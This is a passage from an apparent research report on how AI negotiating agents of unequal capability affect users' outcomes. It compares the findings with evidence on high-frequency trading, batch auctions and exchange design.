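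With books, a stronger agent can even reduce the total value to both users. Suppose two readers would each rate a thriller at 0.9, and the only other book is a cookbook, which the reader with the stronger agent would rate at 0.8 and the other reader at 0.3. If the stronger agent wins the thriller, its user gains 0.1 compared with getting the cookbook, but the other reader loses 0.6.

Giving everyone a separate agent may itself lead to worse results. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated everyday tasks in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of their settings, the group did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. Requiring agents to read their messages before placing a group order fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. A single agent would also prevent deals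 from failing because two bargainers conceal their limits, but it could not be wholly loyal to either side.

### An experiment to settle the question

Project Deal had no market in which every agent ran on Haiku, so it's impossible to tell how much Haiku users lost because their own agents were weak and how much because other people's were strong. A larger experiment could vary the share of strong agents from none to all and compare prices with each side's reservation price, which researchers would record in advance. Deals between two weak agents would help separate the two causes, because adverse selection should make those deals worse as the share of strong agents rises.

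Participants in a further study should be strangers spending their own money on things that matter to them. Anthropic's volunteers were colleagues who spent money the company had given them, mostly on cheap items. People may forgive a colleague for overcharging them by $3 for a lamp. They would have more reason to check the price of a $10,000 car because they could lose more, so the gap between models might be a different size in such trades, and people might notice it.

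The agents should also come from several companies. Opus and Haiku belong to the same family, in which one model is clearly stronger. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that larger models bargained better within Google's Gemini series, but finds no such pattern across all the models it tested. Models may also find it easier to deal with their relatives. In four of the five kinds of market where that study tested it, GPT-4o closed a higher share of deals with other GPT models than with models from elsewhere. A market made up entirely of Claude agents could therefore be unusually harmonious. (How models from different makers divide a surplus is a separate question.)

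To catch losses from hidden defects, an independent inspector could fully describe half of the items, and buyers could rate all their purchases after a month of use.

Finally, the experiment should test whether telling users which models are negotiating helps them. Researchers could tell half of the users with weak agents which model was on each side, then let everyone change their limits before a second round. If the informed users became more cautious and lost less, disclosure would be a simple remedy. If two-thirds of users really prefer the better model's results, testing whether users notice the difference without being told would take about 70 people who had tried both models.

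## What predicts the split when models from different makers bargain

In Anthropic's marketplaces, users whose agents ran on the stronger Claude model got better deals. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites this work and a few other studies as early evidence of "predictable losses for the ill-equipped agent". How two models rank in general ability predicts fairly well which user will gain when both models come from the same company. It predicts less well across companies, because models also differ in how they play the buyer and the seller.

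### A contract with one secret

Liang and Xu tested this most thoroughly, in supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a shop can resell it for $60. Their agents bargain over how many units the shop will take and how much it will pay in total. Average demand is equally likely to be about 80 units or about 40, and only the shop's agent knows which. Unsold units are worth nothing. If demand averages 80, the best order is 80 units, of which the shop will sell about 76 on average because demand sometimes falls short. That leaves a surplus of about $2,160 for the two sides to split. If demand averages 40, the surplus is about $960.

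Both agents know everything else, including each side's patience, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.9. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and if they don't reach a deal, both get nothing.

Liang and Xu compared the agents' results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs correctly after every move. In this equilibrium, a buyer that goes first reveals its demand through the size of its order, and the seller accepts at once. A seller that goes first makes an offer suited to a buyer with high demand. A high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. The two sides reach agreement in 1.25 rounds on average and lose almost none of the surplus.

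The AI agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds. Sellers that went first offered about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of tailoring the offer to one kind of shop. At the announced levels of patience, the agents lost another 21% to 34% of the surplus to delay. Because agents exchange offers in seconds, Liang and Xu treat that figure as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses.

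Buyers' agents made poor use of their private knowledge of demand. A shop with high demand can pretend to have low demand to pay less, but then it can order only 40 units. With these figures, pretending leaves the shop better off only if the seller would otherwise take more than about 80% of the surplus, which in theory happens when the buyer is very impatient. The agents sometimes pretended, but did so least often when the buyer was impatient.

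The buyer's secret concerns a private value, because the seller earns the same from a given contract whatever demand turns out to be. The experiment therefore tests bargaining theory and can't detect adverse selection.

### Deals that lose money

A shop with low demand that orders 40 units can expect about $2,160 in sales, so it loses money if it pays the seller more than that. Liang and Xu told the agents to refuse such deals, but the weakest tier of models still accepted one in about a fifth of negotiations, while the higher tiers almost never did.

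Two old models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, caused most of the problems, with rates of 36.2% and 20.0%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the weakest tier, had a rate of only 2.9%. It and all six models in the higher tiers are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are not reasoning models, but they are also the oldest of the nine, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

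In about four-fifths of the loss-making deals that Liang and Xu classified, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, whereas a buyer has to work out expected sales from uncertain demand. A short program can do that calculation before the agent signs, and Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models. This check would prevent the worst deals, but it would not make the agent better at bargaining.

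Agents make similar errors in consumer sales. Zhu and colleagues had nine models buy and sell phones, cars and houses. Six of the nine exceeded the buyer's budget in fewer than 3% of cases, but GPT-3.5 did so in 6% and Qwen2.5-7B in 12%. Some buyers' agents paid more than the list price. Often, the seller had asked about the budget and the buyer's agent had disclosed one above the list price, despite instructions to keep the budget private unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that budget. DeepSeek's models and the newer OpenAI ones never overpaid in this way.

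### Hard buyers and soft sellers

When each model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Because both sides used the same model, these figures reflect how each model plays a buyer compared with how it plays a seller, not a difference in skill between the two sides.

Liang and Xu then paired the three companies' flagships with one another. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus, including the results against copies. (The 59% for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the other figures they report.)

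| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept an average of only 27% against the other two companies' models. As a buyer, it got more than either of them from every seller. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest in these mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer, but that average includes easy wins when Qwen3-Max was the seller, and Qwen3-Max never faced a seller that weak in the mixed pairings. Someone who picked Qwen3-Max for its general ability would have done well when buying and badly when selling.

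The models' reasoning may help explain the split. Gemini-3-Pro typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. When selling, Qwen3-Max usually asked for its cost plus a margin, which gives up much of the surplus when the goods are worth far more to the buyer than they cost to make.

Averaged over both roles, Gemini-3-Pro took 56% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5.2 took 54% against Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's bargaining profile can override capability. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because they used only flagship models in the pairings between companies. It shows that models of the same rank can divide a surplus unevenly, but not that a lower-ranked model can beat a higher-ranked one from another company.

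Between two models from the same company, rank did predict the winner. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the buyer got 52% of the surplus if GPT-5.2 was buying and 35% if it was selling. On the bicycle's $40 surplus, that difference would be worth about $7. All of these negotiations ended in a deal, so GPT-5.2's advantage didn't come from GPT-5-mini failing to reach one. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out slightly longer than GPT-5-mini and earned $931 on average, compared with $680.

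Zhu and colleagues also found that rank predicts bargaining results among models from the same family. They tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the larger versions generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

### The seller's model matters more

Upgrading the seller from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised its share of the surplus by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the buyer, while the same upgrade raised the buyer's share by 3 to 10 points. Zhu and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two roles. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

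One possible reason is that only the seller in their experiment knew the wholesale cost, so a good seller had more information to work with. But in Liang and Xu's negotiations the buyer had the private information, and the seller's model still mattered more, at least between those two OpenAI models.

The asymmetry also shows in the money weaker agents lost, which was up to 14% of the price when they sold and up to 2% when they bought. The strong model, DeepSeek-R1, paid $1,221,980 on average when it bought from GPT-3.5 and $1,423,090 when it bought from a copy of itself. Stanford HAI's account of this work treated the 14% as a share of profit, but Zhu and colleagues calculated it from prices. As a share of profit, the loss would be larger. Houses dominate these averages because they cost so much more than phones, and the comparison covers only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a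 deal.

Leaving out failed deals matters because a seller makes no profit when a sale falls through. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale of any seller but closed few sales. GPT-4.1 had both good margins and a good rate of sales, and so made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

### Why patience appears to decide nearly everything

In Liang and Xu's analysis, four factors (the two sides' announced patience, demand, who went first and the model's tier) together explain only 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share between deals. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of that explained variation to patience, which therefore explains about 14% of the total.

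The choice of deals also gave capability little chance to affect the split, because models always bargained against copies of themselves, so a better seller faced an equally good buyer. The four factors did not include the company that made the model, but a rough calculation from the average shares suggests that it would explain about as much as patience does.

Patience also varied much more than it would in most real deals. At a patience of 0.4, a deal two rounds later is worth 16% of what it is worth now. If Liang and Xu had varied patience between 0.85 and 0.95, it would presumably have explained much less.

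The agents' splits shifted in the direction Rubinstein's formula predicts, but by much less. With a patient seller and a very impatient buyer, the formula predicts that the buyer gets 13% of the surplus, but the buyer got 40%. With a patient buyer and a very impatient seller, it predicts 91% for the buyer, who got 71%. All nine models produced splits closer to even than the formula predicts, which protects a user who is in a hurry.

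Liang and Xu also tested what happens when an agent acts more or less patient than its principal is. When waiting cost the principal little, every model did best as a seller, on average, if it acted as patient as its principal. As buyers, five of the nine did better when told to act less patient, the opposite of what simple bargaining theory recommends. When waiting cost more, seven of the nine did better as sellers when told to act more patient. In all these tests, the opponent took the announced patience as fact. A real opponent, like the house seller in Schelling's example, would have reason to doubt it.

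### Agents that ignore a strong position

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested whether models take advantage of good alternatives and spare time. In a simulated house sale, the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models bargained against copies of themselves, and two of the four typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, which gave the buyer all the gain from the deal.

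Shah and colleagues then changed the instructions so that one side or both had a strong alternative and plenty of time, or a weak alternative and a deadline. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 even when the buyer held the strong position. GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all six combinations when the instructions left out details of the house and similar properties nearby. With those details, it settled between $230,000 and $233,800, so the background information affected the price more than either side's bargaining strength did.

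Bargaining theory sometimes justifies ignoring an alternative, but ignoring a deadline is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues tested four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to establish their conclusion that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's tests did exploit a seller who was in a hurry.

### What the principal writes

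In the MIT contest, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) invited 278 people to write the agents' instructions and compared what they wrote. Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and self-interest).

Warm agents did better overall because they closed more deals. In talks over several issues, such as a job or rental contract, they earned fewer points than colder agents when they reached agreement. Dominant agents took more from each completed deal, but their talks failed more often. Suppose a warm agent closes 95% of its bicycle deals and earns $18 on each, while a dominant one closes 65% and earns $24. The warm agent averages $17.10 per attempt and the dominant one $15.60. But if the user can gain $15 elsewhere whenever talks fail, the averages become $17.85 for the warm agent and $20.85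 for the dominant one. The better style therefore depends on the user's alternatives. A model's general ranking can't account for those alternatives, and it doesn't measure how well the model resists prompt injection.

*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, reports even clearer differences between principals in a used-car experiment. The seller could trade in a Toyota Camry for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving a $4,000 surplus to divide. Each participant wrote one strategy for the buyer's agent and another for the seller's, could test both as often as they liked, and earned more if the agents did well. Although everyone had the same goal, participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and a numerical representation of the text they wrote explained 63%. The paper also reports that better models made "not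 much of a difference".

This seems to contradict Anthropic's experiments, in which the model mattered and the instructions hardly did. But Anthropic mainly compared friendly agents with aggressive ones, while people in the car experiment wrote whole strategies, which gave them much more room to write a bad one. Giving both sides a better model shouldn't change the average split much, so only an experiment that upgraded one side at a time would conflict with Anthropic's result about models.

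### Fewer errors, but still a gap

Weaker models are making fewer gross errors, but they still get worse prices. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 newer models run a simulated online business for a year and buy stock from simulated suppliers. Of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal. Accepting the supplier's first quote scored 0.5, and bargaining down to the supplier's cost would score 1. The models ranged from 0.60 for Kimi K2.6, about a fifth of the way from the quote to the cost, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.7, about three-fifths of the way. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style.

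The suppliers followed set patterns of behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens when a strong agent bargains against a weak one. The gap between two such agents could last even longer. *PieArena* (2026) points out that a negotiation gets harder as the opponent improves, so there is no fixed score at which every model is good enough.

A weak agent may cost its user most when there is little surplus to divide. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that weaker models performed well only when the buyer's limit was far above the seller's. Stronger models did consistently well across goods of different prices.

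General ability may also matter less once companies train agents specifically to bargain. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models against a leading one, and *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) says this kind of training has made agents better at one-to-one trade. It also reports that leading models focus on the current bid and neglect other possible buyers, which could cost a seller more than poor haggling. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, purpose-built statistical agents extracted more surplus than either people or leading language models, although others often rejected their aggressive proposals. A specialized agent might therefore beat a more expensive general-purpose model.

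The size of the remaining gap is hard to estimate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can change with the model and the software that runs the negotiation, so a percentage from one experiment may not hold in another.

### Separating information, skill and style

Bargaining theory correctly predicts that a capability gap can be costly even when the goods have no hidden defects, and that stronger agents close more deals. In Liang and Xu's tests, the deal rate rose from 96.8% for the weakest tier to 100% for the flagship models. Rubinstein's formula does not predict the exact split, because pairs of agents with the same announced patience divided the surplus very differently.

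The weakest agents accepted contracts that lost money. Adverse selection models predict that weak agents will instead become cautious if they know their position. These experiments couldn't test those models' main predictions, that the loss grows with hidden differences in quality and that strong agents worsen prices even for people who never meet them, because they used private values and separate pairs.

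Knowing more than the other side hasn't had a consistent effect either. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a supplier's agent that knew the purchaser's limit used it to anchor the price, but the informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' tests gave away more than half the surplus.

A single experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could have a strong and a weak model from each of several companies trade used phones, with each model in a pair playing both buyer and seller. They would randomize whether each agent saw the phone's battery records and whether it knew the other side's limit. Half of the agents would choose their own offers. The rest would follow a fixed rule that set their opening demand and the size of each concession, leaving the model to write the messages and decide when to accept.

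If Qwen3-Max stopped losing as a seller under the fixed rule, its weakness would be its bargaining style, which a line of instructions could correct. If GPT-5.2 still beat GPT-5-mini when both followed the rule and had the same information about the phone and each other's limits, its remaining advantage would be skill in persuading the other side and judging when to accept. If a model's lead grew when both sides could see the battery records but had to interpret them, that would be the first direct sign of adverse selection between agents. Results varied so much in Liang and Xu's negotiations that each condition would need roughly 400 deals to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

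## What faster trading algorithms did to slower investors

Most experiments with AI agents have lasted days or weeks and used invented deals. On stock exchanges, programs of unequal capability have traded for real money for much longer. High-frequency traders are firms that trade their own money using programs that place and cancel orders within millionths of a second. By the late 2000s, according to Aldridge, they had taken over market making on most exchanges. They often trade against other software, because brokers use slower programs to carry out customers' orders. Like a delegated agent, a broker's program buys or sells for a customer within limits the customer has set.

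### Cheaper trades for small investors

Early evidence on fast trading was favourable. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. In 2014, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which brings prices closer to what shares are worth. The evidence on stability is less favourable. Aldridge recounts that high-frequency traders did not start the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, but made it worse.

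Small investors gain the most from a narrower spread because the best quote usually covers their whole order. If faster market makers cut the spread on a share from four cents to two, someone who buys 100 shares saves $1.

Faster trading can lower or raise investors' costs, depending on which firms become faster. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites a study of each effect. When a Swedish exchange offered faster connections that helped market makers, the firms that quote prices, manage their holdings, the spreads investors actually paid fell by 2.0%. In the United States, those spreads fell by 2.6% when rain disrupted the links of some traders who profit from other firms' outdated quotes.

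### How a fast trader hits an outdated quote

Suppose a market maker offers to sell 100 shares at $100.02 and to buy 100 at $99.98. Then a related price jumps, perhaps that of a stock index contract, and the shares are now worth $100.50 each. The market maker's computer detects the jump and tries to cancel the offer to sell. Five other firms, all equally fast, detect it too and send orders to buy at $100.02.

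Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The market maker has one message competing against five from its rivals, so it loses the race five times in six. The rival that wins makes 48 cents a share, or $48 on 100 shares.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, showed that investors end up paying for these races. To simplify their argument using the same numbers, suppose 24 investors trade 100 shares each at the market maker's quotes for every such jump. Each investor pays $2 in total because of the gap between the quote and the share's value of $100, so the market maker collects $48. It loses $48 in five races out of six, an average loss of $40 per race, and keeps $8. Each of its five rivals wins one race in six and also averages $8. All six firms earn the same, so none has a reason to switch between quoting and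 racing.

| Per price jump | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 24 investors together | −$48 |
| Market maker | $8 |
| Five rival firms together | $40 |

If there were 12 firms instead of six, each would average $4 and investors would still pay $48. Faster computers would not help investors either. To avoid falling behind, each firm would spend money on speed, up to the amount it expected to gain, and the firms would then be as evenly matched as before.

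In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the spread exists because some customers know more than the market maker. In this example, everyone sees the same news, and the spread exists because someone may act on it first. Adverse selection can therefore arise without private information, which strengthens the case for comparing a skilled agent with an informed trader.

### Half a basis point in London

Ordinary exchange data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel an order, so researchers can see who won a race but not who lost, and can't be sure there was a race at all. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) solved this problem in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* by using a record of the messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange. The record contained 2.2 billion messages, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary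 by the American economic research organisation NBER. It covered every stock in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies, for 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the largest companies. Races most commonly lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses, so most of the racing was between leading firms of similar speed. It affected ordinary investors through the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices.

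The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost about 0.5 basis points (0.005%) across all trading, or about 50 cents on $10,000 of shares. That would add up to around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Rules that ended the races would reduce investors' trading costs, apart from fees, by an estimated 17%.

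The losses from weak bargaining agents are much larger in proportion. Buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and about an eighth more in Project Deal. Even the 2% is 400 times the London figure. The comparison is rough, because the London figure averages over all trades while the experiments compared deals in which one side had a weaker agent, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. Investors in London could see a public quote, which rival firms competed to improve. Two agents haggling over a used bicycle have no such quote, so a weaker agent can concede far more before anything looks wrong.

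### Reading a large order

A pension fund that wants $2 million of one company's shares can't buy them all at the best quote. Its broker's program divides the purchase into small orders and sends them out over hours or days. The spread on each order matters less to the fund than how far the price rises while the program is buying. If other traders work out that a large buyer is active, they can buy too and push the price up sooner.

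*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) tested whether this happens. Four large investors gave the researchers records of 5,136 such orders in Swedish shares from 2011 to early 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million and took 156 trades over just over four hours. The exchange disclosed who was behind each trade, so the researchers could follow ten large high-frequency firms by name.

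They considered three ways in which fast traders might respond to a large buyer:

- Market making: they sell to the buyer and later buy the shares back at a lower price.
- Predatory trading: they buy straight away, push the price up and sell to the buyer near the end.
- Back-running: they take time to recognise an informed buyer, then buy alongside it.

None of these fitted perfectly. The fast traders first sold to the buyer, as market makers would. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, they started buying, and bought far more than they had sold. To check whether market conditions alone could explain this, van Kervel and Menkveld looked at similar periods when none of the four investors was trading. The early selling appeared there too but the later buying did not, so the fast traders seem to have detected the order itself.

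The fast traders joined the orders that carried the most information. A one-standard-deviation increase in this late buying was associated with a lasting price rise of 15 basis points instead of 6, $4,480 more in costs for the investor, and $850 more in gross profit for the fast traders. On an average order, $4,480 is about 20 basis points, 40 times the average cost of the London races. Banks and hedge funds that also noticed the order may have received some of the difference between the two amounts, but the data did not separate them from other traders.

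These figures don't prove that detection caused the loss. A fund with valuable information pushes the price further whoever else is trading, so the fast traders may have joined orders that would have been expensive anyway. Van Kervel and Menkveld also point out that human brokers used to see their clients' orders directly and could tip off other traders, so the problem may once have been worse. If fast traders compete hard, they may accept losses in the first few hours to find the orders worth following. Small investors would then get better prices at the expense of large ones.

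In Canada, Korajczyk and Murphy found the same switch from selling to buying, although they had to infer from trading patterns which traders were fast and which trades belonged to a large order. They also found that large orders cost more when fast traders were likely to be supplying less liquidity. Institutions can therefore lose both when fast traders trade in the same direction as a large order and when they stop quoting.

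Large investors appear to know the danger of being detected. Half of their information took about three hours to reach the price, which fits Kyle's prediction that an informed trader will buy cautiously to stay hidden. The investors' share of trading volume fell by about half once fast traders joined in.

This is the closest example in the financial record to one delegated agent predicting another's behavior. The fund knows more about the company, but the fast trader is better at predicting what the fund's program will do next. An informed share trader can therefore lose money in the same way as a haggler who reveals their price limit.

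### Auctions and delays

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending the races with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, then fills them together at a single price, set where supply meets demand. Arrival time within the interval makes no difference.

In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to withdraw its offer at $100.02. If it didn't, its five rivals would have to outbid one another for the 100 shares, pushing the price towards $100.50 and leaving the market maker with little or no loss. Suppose the interval is five seconds and the market maker is a thousandth of a second slower than its rivals. Its slowness matters only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of a second, which happens one time in 5,000. A market maker that needed ten seconds to react would still be at risk of a loss, so auctions protect firms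 that are slightly slow but not those that fail to understand the news.

No trade can take place between batch auctions, so urgent traders have to wait and new information reaches the price later. Aldridge, whose company is developing a rival market design, considers this a serious drawback. In Europe, some exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. A 2019 review by the European securities regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions used a reference price set elsewhere. *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (2023) found that shifting trading into such auctions reduced adverse selection, but also made trading harder and prices less informative. Because these auctions rely on prices from the continuous market, they don't show what would happen without it.

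A simpler remedy is a speed bump, which delays incoming orders for a fixed or random time. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Delaying every message equally would not change the sequence in which they arrive, so the delay protects a waiting order only if that order's price can change in the meantime, for instance because the exchange updates it automatically.

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, used a selective delay that held up orders to trade at existing quotes but let market makers post new quotes without waiting. This kind of delay can protect market makers at an investor's expense. Suppose an investor's program sends half an order to a fast exchange and half to one with a selective delay. When the first half trades, market makers on the second exchange notice and withdraw their quotes before the other half gets through.

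### Taiwan does the reverse

Taiwan's stock exchange offers a rare test of auctions across a whole market, because it traded mainly by auction long after other large exchanges had adopted continuous trading. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions in steps from 25 seconds to five. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market worked better overall with shorter intervals. The exchange switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020.

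Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies before and after the switch. The pandemic was spreading at the same time, so they used similar Korean companies to estimate what would have happened without the switch.

| Cost in the 100 largest companies | Change after the switch |
|---|---|
| Adverse selection | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | −10.9% |
| Quoted spread | +13.3% |
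| Spread investors actually paid | +5.1% |

Adverse selection rose sharply, as Budish, Cramton and Shim had predicted. Most of the increase did not reach investors because market makers' other costs and profits, which had been a much larger part of the spread, fell. A $10,000 purchase cost about 57 cents more, close to the London figure. In the least traded third of these companies, the two effects cancelled out.

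A 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang also covers smaller companies and is more favourable to continuous trading. Aldridge reports that it found trading became easier and prices more accurate in small and medium-sized companies, but prices became only marginally more accurate in the largest ones. The two studies can be reconciled because races are most common in heavily traded shares, so the largest companies should suffer most from continuous trading and benefit least from the extra opportunities to trade.

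Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) concludes that continuous trading brings lower spreads and better prices. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a stake in continuous trading, and its conclusion does not fit the largest companies, where spreads widened.

Trading in the smaller companies' shares became easier, but Lee, Riccò and Wang found that faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors lost more. Average spreads alone would not have shown this. Average prices in a marketplace for AI agents could similarly improve while the users of weak agents do worse.

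Individual investors had also lost money under auctions. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) examined every investor's trades in Taiwan in the late 1990s, when the market still used auctions. Trading reduced individuals' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points. Nearly all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price already on offer instead of waiting for a better one. A slower market protects people from traders who react faster, but they can still lose money through poor decisions about what to buy and when.

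Individuals lost more after 2020, perhaps because fast traders traded against their outdated orders, or because continuous trading tempted them to trade more often and so make more bad trades. A higher loss per trade after the switch than before it would favour the first explanation, while a similar loss per trade on more trades would favour the second.

Trading volume also rose after the switch, and exchanges earn more when people trade more. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why so few exchanges have adopted auctions. A marketplace for agents that takes a percentage of every sale would have a similar incentive to keep a rule that produces more deals, even if it also costs the users of weaker agents more.

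### Agents that take the first offer

Shopping agents could start a speed race of their own. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors, whose agents sent them offers. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later offer. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most when hiring contractors, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. The order of the search results mattered much less, and the leading models chose about equally often from each position in the list.

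A business that deals with agents that take the first offer gains more by replying quickly than by lowering its price. Suppose sellers' offers for comparable bicycles are equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 and $80. An agent that takes the first offer pays $65 on average. If it took the cheapest of three offers, it would pay an average of $57.50, or about $52.70 with ten offers.

Customers lose nothing when their agents choose the first of several equally good offers, so the percentages alone do not show that customers lost money, but another of Microsoft's tests suggests that they did. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Microsoft suggests that the longer list led agents to approach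 more businesses that suited the customer badly, and that the agents accepted early offers from some of them. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted more businesses when the list was longer, but its customers did no better.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may compare offers more carefully, although the leading models in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* still neglected rival buyers.

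A user can fix part of this without any new market rule. The buyer of a bicycle can tell an agent to collect offers until six o'clock and only then compare them, which turns the purchase into a small batch auction. The delay would also help sellers who are at work when the request arrives. An investor can't do the same for shares, because waiting doesn't stop other firms from racing to hit the market maker's quote. The bicycle buyer might lose the best bicycle to someone else while waiting. A marketplace could reduce that risk by making every seller wait until the same deadline, though sellers who want to close quickly might go elsewhere.

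### Where speed matters in haggling, and where inference does

Once two agents are bargaining alone, reacting a millisecond sooner gives neither an advantage, so most findings about latency races don't apply. Neither can lose the deal to a rival in that time, and the price depends on how well each judges the other's limit, patience and alternatives.

The lessons from faster trading apply to goods at posted prices that any agent can accept immediately. Suppose someone lists a collectible card for $20, and a tournament result raises its value to $80. An agent that follows the results could buy every card still listed at the old price before the owners hear the news. Each owner would lose $60 without any haggling. A rule that held offers for an hour before a sale became final would give owners, or their slower agents, time to change the price.

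The evidence on large orders carries over better, especially to firms that buy the same thing many times. Suppose a company's agent buys 200 refurbished laptops from dozens of sellers. If the sellers' agents notice the pattern after 50 purchases and raise their prices by $20, the remaining 150 laptops cost the company $3,000 more. A delay of a few seconds would not prevent this, since the fast traders in Sweden changed direction only after about seven hours. A person buying one bicycle leaves no pattern of purchases, but if their agent mentions a deadline, that one sentence can reveal as much as a seller might infer from dozens of trades.

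An experiment could measure the two effects separately. Researchers could have sellers' agents compete for a buyer, delay some replies at random, and make some of the late offers better. Half of the buyers' agents could accept at any time, and the other half would have to wait for a deadline. If the deadline removed most of the loss, speed would be the main problem and a simple rule would solve it. The record should include every refused, late and withdrawn offer, because the London study depended on having data on the losers as well as the winners. A marketplace's logs may already contain these offers.

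To test inference, researchers would have the buyer's agent buy 50 identical laptops, one at a time, from sellers' agents running either a strong or a weak model. Only half of the sellers would see the record of earlier purchases. The researchers would hold the buyer's limit and the number of rival sellers constant. If prices rose over the 50 purchases only when strong agents could see the record, hiding it would protect the buyer better than slowing the agents down. If strong agents got higher prices even without the record, they would be inferring what they needed from the conversation itself, and the buyer would need an agent that reveals less.

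## Whether it helps or hurts to be recognised as the weaker side

Someone with a weak agent can sometimes do better by revealing more. In share trading, a customer can get a better price when the other side knows the customer has no special information. But a garage can quote a higher price to a driver who sounds uninformed when phoning about a repair. What an agent should say about itself therefore depends on which of these situations its user is in.

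### Why market makers like customers who know nothing

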